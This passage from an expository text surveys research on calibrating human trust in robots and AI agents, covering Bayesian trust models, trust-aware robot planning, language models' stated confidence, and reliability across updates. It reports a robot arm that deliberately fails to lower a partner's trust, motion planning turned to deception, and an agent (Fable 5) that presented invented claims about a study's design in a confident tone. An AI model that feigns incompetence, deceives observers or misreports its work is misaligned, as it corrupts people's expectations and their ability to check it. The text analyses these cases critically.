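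Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones in a surveillance task. The drones' threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model fitted separate starting values and weights to each person, using their early ratings and what it had learned from the other participants. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly smaller than that of earlier models. Guo and Yang distinguish three types of people, "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", so a robot that assumed an average partner would misjudge some people badly. The test measured only how well the model predicted people's ratings, so it does not show whether they trusted the drones a sensible amount.

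People also learn about robots from one another. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, where a person who hears how much a colleague trusts a robot adjusts her own trust in it. The model depends on colleagues reporting their trust truthfully. In a team, a colleague who gives too much weight to a single dropped part can also pass her mistake on to people who never saw the drop.

A robot that has detected misplaced trust can try to correct it. In 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested a simple way to do this with 116 people, who inspected roads for potholes using a simulated drone. Participants could leave the inspection to the drone or do it themselves, and the drone became less reliable in some kinds of weather. A program inferred from their choices when they were relying on the drone too much and gave them a cue to reconsider. The cues significantly helped people who were overtrusting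 the drone. But the program could recognise overtrust only because it had a good estimate of the drone's reliability in each kind of weather, and a robot in an ordinary workshop may not have such an estimate.

### Choosing which object to move first

The worker will also revise her expectations after watching the robot, so the robot can influence them by choosing the order of its jobs. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), using a robot arm that helps a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. When the arm starts towards an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick the object up herself. The scoring table lists the points the team earns. Its last row, added here, shows how likely the robot must be to succeed before letting it continue is the better choice.

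| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break-even success rate | 0% | 67% | 75% |

The break-even rates follow from the reliance threshold used earlier, *L* / (*B* + *L*). A person with little trust can still let the robot take the bottles, because dropping one causes no loss, but she should stop it from taking the glass.

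Chen and colleagues model the robot's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for choosing a series of actions when some relevant facts are hidden. Here the hidden fact is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the robot assigns a probability to each level. For each object, it calculates how likely she is to step in at each level of trust. After she acts, it updates the probabilities based on her choice and whether the robot succeeded. It then picks the object it expects to lead to the most points over the whole task, taking into account how each outcome will affect her trust.

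The robot's model allows for her not following the break-even rate exactly. If she thinks the robot has a 90 per cent chance with the glass, letting it continue is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points on average, and the model predicts that she will do so 86 per cent of the time. If she puts its chance at 60 per cent, the average is −1.8 points and the prediction falls to 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online to learn how trust changes and how it affects people's choices. A model of those choices fitted the data only slightly better when it included trust.

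The resulting plan was to move the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and began with the glass, which was worth the most points. Both robots always succeeded. When the robot took trust into account, the 201 participants in an online experiment stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, nobody stepped in for the can when the robot took trust into account, and interventions for the glass fell by 71 per cent. Teams with the robot that considered trust earned significantly more points in both experiments. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly, probably in part because people who watched the other robot move the glass successfully at the start gained a great deal of trust at once.

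The mathematics added little in practice here, because anyone could have told the robot to leave the glass until last. The experiments were also an easy test, because the robot never failed, so any increase in trust made people's expectations more accurate. Moving a plastic bottle is weak evidence that a robot can move a wine glass. Watching the robot move the bottles would not have reassured a worker much if her trust had high functional specificity, and her caution would have been justified if the robot had been clumsier.

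Chen and colleagues simulate a clumsier robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten, so the team does better if the person steps in. They allow the robot to fail on purpose, and they reduce the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The robot now reaches for the can first, to find out how much the person trusts it. If she steps in, her trust is already low and the robot has no need to lower it further. If she lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles, so that she is likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass. This behaviour follows from the rewards and the model of trust, without anyone having programmed it.

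Later researchers have applied the approach to movement through a workspace. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), a robot plans its route while estimating the trust of a person who may take over whenever it meets an obstacle or other incident. As in the table-clearing task, the model represents trust as a single number, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation of their own model.

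### What the robot expects of the person

In a shared task, the robot also has to predict the worker. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2013 to 2023 and distinguishes two things a robot might estimate. "Natural trust" is how far a person trusts the robot, which is what the table-clearing robot estimates. "Artificial trust" is how far the robot should trust the person. The review covers 101 papers, selected from an initial 1,916, that present a mathematical model of either kind of trust for a robotics application and test it in an experiment.

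One example is a robot that helps someone lay a table. If the person often drops plates, the robot may offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. Here the robot is the one deciding how far to trust, and it predicts separately how well the person will do each job. Treating trust as prediction avoids some philosophical difficulties, because it doesn't require the robot to be capable of feeling betrayed.

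The robot can be as badly calibrated as a person, and its mistakes can be hard to undo. Suppose the workshop robot starts with an 80 per cent estimate that the worker will carry a pane of glass safely, and gives this estimate the same weight as evidence from five earlier panes. If she breaks the first two, its estimate falls to 4/7, or 57 per cent. If it hands her panes only when the estimate is above 75 per cent, it will carry every later pane itself and never find out whether the two breakages were bad luck. It needs to let her try again now and then, perhaps with a cheap offcut, just as she might test a robot she had given up on.

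Vinanzi and colleagues also mention robots that estimate trust to decide when an elderly person needs help, or to spot suspicious behaviour in a shop. In these cases, a mistake mainly harms the person the robot has misjudged. The worker can tell her employer that she has stopped dropping glass, but a shopper may not know that a robot has judged her untrustworthy.

The two estimates also affect each other. If the worker doesn't know that the robot predicts she will drop glass, she may think it is faulty when it hesitates to hand her a pane, and start to distrust it. A display that included the robot's forecast of her behaviour would let her correct that forecast.

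### The risk of inflated trust

A robot that can estimate people's trust can also try to inflate it. Chen and colleagues calculated what their robot would do if it aimed for the highest possible trust instead of the most points. If it would probably drop the glass, it would reach for the glass first. People trust the robot least at the beginning, so they are most likely to step in then and prevent a visible failure. If they don't, an early failure damages their trust less than a later one would. The robot would then build a good record with the easier objects. A company that earned more whenever people used its robots might have an incentive to build one that behaves this way.

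Motion planning has the same double use. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. If an engineer replaces the robot's real goal in the formula with a decoy, the robot will choose the path most likely to mislead the observer. People may also suspect deception where there is none. One participant in the tea experiment said that the robot "tricked me" after working with a planner designed only to avoid collisions.

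The usual reply is that designers should reward the robot for what the team achieves together, never for trust itself, and let trust rise or fall as the task requires. Chen and colleagues' simulation supports this. Over 10,000 runs with the fragile glass, the robot that aimed for points averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for the robot that aimed for trust. The difference is small but statistically clear, and it would grow if the penalty for dropping a glass were larger.

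But the robot that did better for the team also deceived its partner by pretending to be clumsy with bottles. We can measure how this affected her expectations with squared errors, as in the Brier score. Suppose the robot can always move a bottle when it tries and succeeds with the glass 10 per cent of the time. Its partner starts out expecting it to succeed 80 per cent of the time with every object. The last column averages the squared difference between her expectation and the robot's real ability over three bottles and a glass.

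| | Expected with bottles | Expected with the glass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 0.15 |
| After deliberate failures with bottles | 40% | 40% | 0.29 |
| After a clear warning about the glass | 80% | 10% | 0.03 |

The arm's deliberate failures lead her to rescue the glass, but they nearly double the error in her expectations, and she may waste effort on bottles for weeks afterwards. A warning protects the glass without making her expectations less accurate. Chen and colleagues chose failures partly because their arm could not speak, but it could have given a warning by approaching the glass and stopping, or by switching on a red lamp.

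Rewarding accurate expectations would rule out both the flattering robot and the one that pretends to be clumsy. But it isn't enough, because a robot that broke every glass would still get a perfect score if its partner expected it to. A better objective would probably reward joint performance while limiting how much the robot may make its partner's expectations less accurate, much as Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far a legible path may depart from a predictable one.

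People still have to choose the robot's reward, and Chen and colleagues set theirs by hand. They also assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. That assumption may hold the first time the robot drops a bottle deliberately. Once its partner knows that it sometimes does this, she can no longer learn much about how well it carries bottles from seeing it drop one, which had been one of her best sources of evidence.

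## Whether displayed confidence and explanations help

The robot arm pretended to be clumsy with bottles because it couldn't speak, but a software agent can write that it is unsure and say why. Robots can do something similar by displaying what they see and plan, but a language model, the kind of program behind most chatbots and software agents, can add a statement of confidence to every answer. These statements are useful if the confidence rises and falls with the chance that the answer is right. If the agent sounds equally sure of its good and bad answers, the reader would do better to ignore its stated confidence.

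### From the model's estimate to the reader's expectation

Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and treat the highest as the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Users seldom see this number and instead read a sentence such as "The answer is probably B". That sentence gives them an accurate expectation only if the model's estimate matches how often it is right, the words reflect that estimate, and the reader infers the same estimate from the words.

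Suppose the workshop worker asks an agent 200 questions about glues and varnishes. The agent gets 90 per cent of the 100 easy questions right and 50 per cent of the 100 hard ones, but she can't tell the easy questions from the hard ones. As with the robot, a right answer saves her 1 minute and a wrong one loses her 3, so she should follow an answer only if she thinks it more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Following all the answers to the easy questions would save her 60 minutes, and following all the answers to the hard ones would lose her 100.

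| | Agent's estimate (easy / hard) | Its words (easy / hard) | Worker expects (easy / hard) | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 90% / 50% | "probably" / "possibly" | 90% / 50% | 60 |
| Estimate is wrong | 90% / 90% | "probably" / "probably" | 90% / 90% | −40 |
| Words ignore the estimate | 90% / 50% | "certainly" / "certainly" | 99% / 99% | −40 |
| Worker misreads the words | 90% / 50% | "probably" / "possibly" | 70% / 40% | 0 |

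A wrong estimate and careless wording waste the same amount of her time, but they need different fixes. More candid wording won't help if the estimate is wrong, because the agent has no information about which answers are doubtful. If the wording ignores the estimate, the agent has that information but doesn't pass it on to her. In the last row, the agent does everything right, but she takes "probably" to mean 70 per cent and follows none of its advice.

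*Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he will "probably" feel better after a night's sleep. The patient has to guess what range of probabilities the doctor means, and may guess wrong. A number is clearer, as long as the reader knows whether it applies to this answer or to the agent's answers on average.

### What people think the model knows

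Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They recorded each model's internal estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. Then they showed people the answer and the model's explanation, and asked them to estimate the same thing.

We can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by picking one of each at random and checking which has the higher confidence. With guessing, the right answer would come out higher 50 per cent of the time. It came out higher 75 to 78 per cent of the time in the models' internal estimates, but only 59 to 60 per cent of the time in people's judgements. The models' estimates therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and most of it did not reach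 the reader.

People also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Someone used to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But this doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

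In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of different lengths. People were more confident when the models said they were surer. Longer explanations also made people more confident, even though nobody had intended the length to convey certainty. But people who read long explanations were no better at spotting wrong answers than people who read a single sentence without reasons.

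Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal estimate. In those cases, people's confidence in its answers was closer to its real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know the subject. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful would be more useful to someone who could look it up or ask a colleague.

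It is unclear why the explanations sounded more confident than the estimates. One suggestion is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another is that once a model has written an answer, it produces whatever text best fits that answer. Steyvers and colleagues did not test either idea.

### How well newer models state their confidence

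Those models are now old, and a user can ask a newer one to state its confidence as a number. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that with suitable prompts, the predictions of post-2025 models agree better with their stated confidence than those of earlier models. This suggests that newer models express their estimates more faithfully, but the estimates themselves can still be wrong.

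ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated probabilities with the Brier score. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was one of the newest.

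A model can also get a better Brier score by answering more questions correctly, so these results don't measure calibration alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but it understated its accuracy on all four types of question.

Results are more mixed for agents that have to find their own evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and asked each model 41 questions three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for every answer, with an average of about 98, but was right 83 per cent of the time. Because its confidence hardly varied, a reader could not use it to decide which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 95 per cent of the time when it stated 90 or more, which matched its average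 stated confidence. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, its accuracy at that level of confidence fell to 89 per cent, while its stated confidence fell by only a point.

The true gaps are probably smaller. An audit found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Sánchez also works for a company and wrote the test documents for the project, so someone else needs to reproduce the results.

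A model can be badly overconfident about unsolved problems and still give useful information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model predicted that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, all with computer-checked proofs.

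| Stated chance of success | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 per cent every time. But when a problem it settled was compared with one it didn't, the settled problem had the higher stated probability about 71 per cent of the time. A mathematician who used the probabilities only to rank the problems, and started with the highest, would have used her time better than one who picked at random.

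Correcting the overconfidence would bring most of the possible improvement in the score. Someone who put 10 per cent on every problem would have scored 0.093. Replacing each stated probability with the actual success rate in its row would have lowered the score only to 0.083, and nobody could have known those rates in advance. The model also looks worse because it chose problems that seemed promising to it. Such a list tends to include many problems whose difficulty the model has underestimated, so its forecasts might have been less inflated for problems that someone else had picked.

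### When a reader can check the explanation

Readers can see from a confidence score that an answer is doubtful, but a good explanation may also help them find the mistake. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in three experiments with university students.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and was 49 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

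The second experiment used ten puzzles, and the AI got four of them wrong. One group of students worked alone. Four other groups of 20 students each saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a fluent written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced it, or its probability for every option. An error counted as caught if the student chose the right answer instead of the AI's wrong one. Students who read the explanation caught 16.2 per cent of the errors (13 out of 80), while those who saw the probabilities caught 37.5 per cent (30 out of 80).

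This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks, because the differences in error recovery across the four groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the AI errors shown to one group may have been easier to catch. All four groups did much better than students working alone, and none was significantly more accurate than another. Even the group with probabilities was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, about what they would have achieved by always copying the AI.

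Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen to 69.5 per cent if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. They worked out this rule afterwards and did not test it on new people, but the result suggests that the probabilities contained information the students didn't use.

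In the third experiment, 80 students answered verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six out of ten questions. This time the written explanations did best.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Caught errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
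| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone. Their gain in accuracy is statistically clear, but their gain in catching errors is less certain because the paper gives the same test result for both, which may be a copying error. Even this group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

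The reversal most likely happened because the students could check these explanations. If an explanation misstates a premise of an LSAT question, the reader can compare it with the passage. Checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder because the reader first has to turn the words back into shapes. But the expert explanations were also in words and helped much less, so this cannot be the whole reason. The probabilities were also less useful here, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, models and explanations all changed together, so the experiments cannot show which change mattered most. They do show that neither explanations nor probabilities were more helpful on both tasks.

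In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were equally confident in their decisions whichever explanation they saw, or if they saw none. They were slightly more confident when the AI displayed high certainty.

When an agent has read hundreds of documents, its user can't check an explanation without knowing where each claim came from. Sánchez therefore wants agents to supply a "receipt" for each claim, a pointer to a passage that someone else can open and compare with the claim. An ordinary citation isn't enough, because the cited text may not support the claim. While helping to write the paper, Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results together with invented statements about how the study worked, in the same confident tone. Sánchez noticed that its account of the study's design was inconsistent,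 challenged it, and then checked the source files. A single incident can't show how often agents do this, but it does show that accurate tables don't guarantee that the text presented with them is accurate.

### Wrong advice and false confidence

Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* that wrong AI advice made people less accurate but much more confident. The report covers *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and chose ones that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

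In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36 and 44 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 and 3 per cent. Across the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The researchers had told the model to answer briefly, so a short, direct answer was apparently enough to make people feel sure.

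Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to trip up the AI. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right has good reason to follow it, and several newer models did get most of these questions right. The experiments don't show how people respond to an AI that is usually correct. They do show that some people gave up answers they would have got right, since using bad advice only to fill in blanks would not have reduced the number of correct answers.

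Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they were more than 50 per cent sure. Those with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, but they got only 17 per cent of the questions right and declined 2 per cent. That works out at an average loss of 6.4 cents a question, compared with 1.3 cents for those without the AI. In a later experiment that repeated the payment rule before every question, people with the AI declined 8 per cent of the time, still far below the 41 per cent for those without it.

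*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes another experiment, which seems to show the opposite. When 440 people received AI advice that disagreed with their own judgement, their confidence fell, most of all among those who rejected the advice. The two findings may be compatible, because these people had a judgement for the AI to contradict, while many of those asked about the turtle probably had no idea what colour it was.

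Prior knowledge also mattered in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports four experiments on AI advisers that argued for true or false claims. The advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if people were already confident of the right answer and could discuss it with the adviser. People who were unsure, or who saw only fixed hints, were as easily persuaded of false claims as of true ones. People who already know part of the answer have the least need for an explanation, but they can check it more easily.

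### Telling people what the model cannot do

A designer could instead warn people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 British adults and software that looks for skin cancer. Each person first read one of five introductions, one of which warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. They then judged 15 of the software's predictions, which came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a heatmap.

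The warning had a small and inconsistent effect on how people judged individual predictions, compared with an introduction that gave no examples. It had no clear effect on their answers to a general trust questionnaire once the researchers adjusted for initial trust. This is not very surprising, because the warning gave people a reason to be more careful overall but no way to tell which of the 15 predictions to doubt. If they were warned that the software does worse on dark skin, they would at least know when to be careful.

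The particular predictions people saw seemed to matter far more than the introductions. The researchers had divided the cases into five sets. The set a person received accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between their trust in individual predictions and the software's actual performance, while the introductions added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues think people noticed how good the predictions in their set were. But the set also determined the performance figure that the researchers compared each person's trust with. If everyone reported 70 per cent trust whatever they saw, people whose set was 70 per cent accurate would look perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 50 per cent accurate would be 20 points out, though neither group had noticed anything. The set accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

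People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless they saw the correct answers. A user of a skin cancer app might wait weeks for a biopsy to show whether a prediction was correct, and if the app reports that a mole is harmless, she may never have the biopsy.

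## How far past behaviour supports a prediction

The workshop worker, unlike the user of a skin cancer app, soon finds out whether the robot was right, so she can keep a record and expect it to perform as it has before. People also draw on what they know about how a machine works and what it is for, but a track record is usually the easiest evidence to get. How well it supports a prediction depends on how long it is and how closely the next job resembles the earlier ones.

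### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent has done a job *n* times without failing. If it fails with probability *f* each time, the chance of a clean record of that length is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we can set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *f*:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 such runs, the bound is about 1 per cent. An agent that fails one time in a hundred would still get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

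This bound is deliberately cautious. For a best guess, the worker can update a prior with the earlier formula. If she starts with an expected success rate of 50 per cent and gives it the weight of two deliveries, 300 clean deliveries lower her estimate of the failure rate to 1 in 302, or 0.33 per cent. The best guess is the right figure if she cares only about her average time. If her break-even rate is 99 per cent, she should start to rely on the robot after 99 clean deliveries, though she needs about 300 to be 95 per cent confident that it is that good. If a failure could injure someone, her employer would reasonably insist on the stricter standard and a much longer record.

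Software agents often do jobs with many steps, and a low failure rate per step can produce a high failure rate for the whole job. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the job, an agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of steps will complete a 100-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The last column of the table gives the number of steps without a failure that a user would have to see to be 95 per cent confident of each success rate.

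| Success rate per step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps | Clean steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 30,000 |

These figures assume that the trials are independent, that the agent doesn't change, and that the next job comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones, but all three assumptions can be false for AI agents.

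Failures often cluster, so they are not independent. Suppose an agent fails on one step in ten in a tenth of its jobs and never fails in the rest. It succeeds on 99 per cent of steps, but it completes about 90 per cent of its 100-step jobs, rather than the 37 per cent expected if failures were independent. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will also complete more jobs than the table shows. But clustering makes a clean record weaker evidence. If 300 runs consist of 30 kinds of job repeated ten times each, and the agent always handles the same kind in the same way, the user has seen only 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate for a new kind of job is then about 10 per cent.

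Agents change when companies update the models they run on. The conditions they work in change too, as when Summer Yue moved her email agent from a test inbox to her real one. A good record can lead to such a change, because people tend to give harder jobs to an agent that has done well with easy ones.

### Whether more capable agents are more consistent

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how far agents repeat themselves. They gave each task to an agent five times. If it succeeded in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task was

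(2*p* − 1)²,

and they averaged this over all tasks.

| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Suppose two agents both succeed 60 per cent of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks, so it scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks to give it. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task and scores 0.04. It might approve a customer's refund in three runs and refuse the same request in the other two, and its record would not help anyone predict which answer a customer will get. With only five runs per task, an agent whose results were pure coin flips would average 0.2, not zero.

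Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether agents took similar actions in a similar order and used similar amounts of computing. To measure "predictability", they asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then calculated how well the ratings matched its success rate, how often a success had a higher rating than a failure, and the Brier score. This is narrower than a person's ability to foresee what an agent will do. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness (coping with rephrased instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats) and one minus the Brier score. They report safety separately because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

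The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline.

Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and very small in the general tasks. Even the newest agents often failed when they repeated a task they had just done correctly. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with faulty tools, yet many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

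Recent models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. But on the general tasks, the agents got no better at assigning higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Another possible reason is that an agent gets a perfect consistency score if it fails a task every time. The measures are therefore not fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues meant them to be. The Brier score also tends to improve as accuracy rises. That alone should have raised overall reliability, which makes the small gain more striking.

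High capability guarantees reliability only in an agent that never fails. The limits of the evidence are a more serious objection. Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks with one set-up for each, and companies have released stronger models since. Where a model allowed it, they also turned off the random sampling that normally varies its output, so agents may be less consistent in everyday use.

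### Updates that upset expectations

Learning a consistent agent's weaknesses helps a user predict when it will be right, but an update can change those weaknesses. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes with elderly patients. Nobody tells her about the change, so she keeps relying on it for those patients.

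Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in an online game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or sound. Players could accept the label, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain. Accepting paid only when Marvin was more than 16 / (4 + 16), or 80 per cent, likely to be right. Marvin's overall accuracy was exactly 80 per cent, so players could expect to make money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

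Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. The table shows the worst case, in which a player has learned Marvin's mistakes perfectly and, after the update, all of its mistakes are on objects she trusts it with.

| | Accepts right labels | Accepts wrong labels | Does it herself | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.2 cents |
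| After it, with her old expectations | 65% | 15% | 20% | 0.2 cents |
| After it, once she has relearned | 85% | 0% | 15% | 3.4 cents |

The real results went in the same direction. Players whose update introduced new kinds of mistake earned less than players with no update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. Players whose update only removed mistakes earned more. Relearning was easier in the game than it would be in a hospital. Players saw the result of every decision at once and could relearn within a few dozen rounds, while the doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient comes back.

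Developers can reduce the problem by training a new version with an extra penalty for mistakes that the old version didn't make. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations with data on criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the penalty prevented some of the new mistakes with little loss of accuracy, but preventing most of them reduced accuracy more.

Language models have the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small, openly available models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

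The pattern also appears in commercial models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge how relevant a search result is to a query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7 per cent of the cases that the older version had got right. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, this share was 4.8 per cent with a simple prompt and 11.5 per cent with one based on a detailed rubric.

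Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because a model's answers can vary between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers comparing 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when they repeated a question to the same version. It also describes a result from Kirgis and colleagues that is harder to attribute to chance. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single name that the company can redirect to an updated version. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A user who tracked the model by that name would have had no reason to start a new record of its behaviour.

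After an update, the old record is still some evidence of how the agent will behave, since successive versions usually have much in common, but it becomes a weaker prior. The user can rerun some old jobs whose right answers she knows, but even 30 reruns without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 10 per cent.

### What an agent states and what it does

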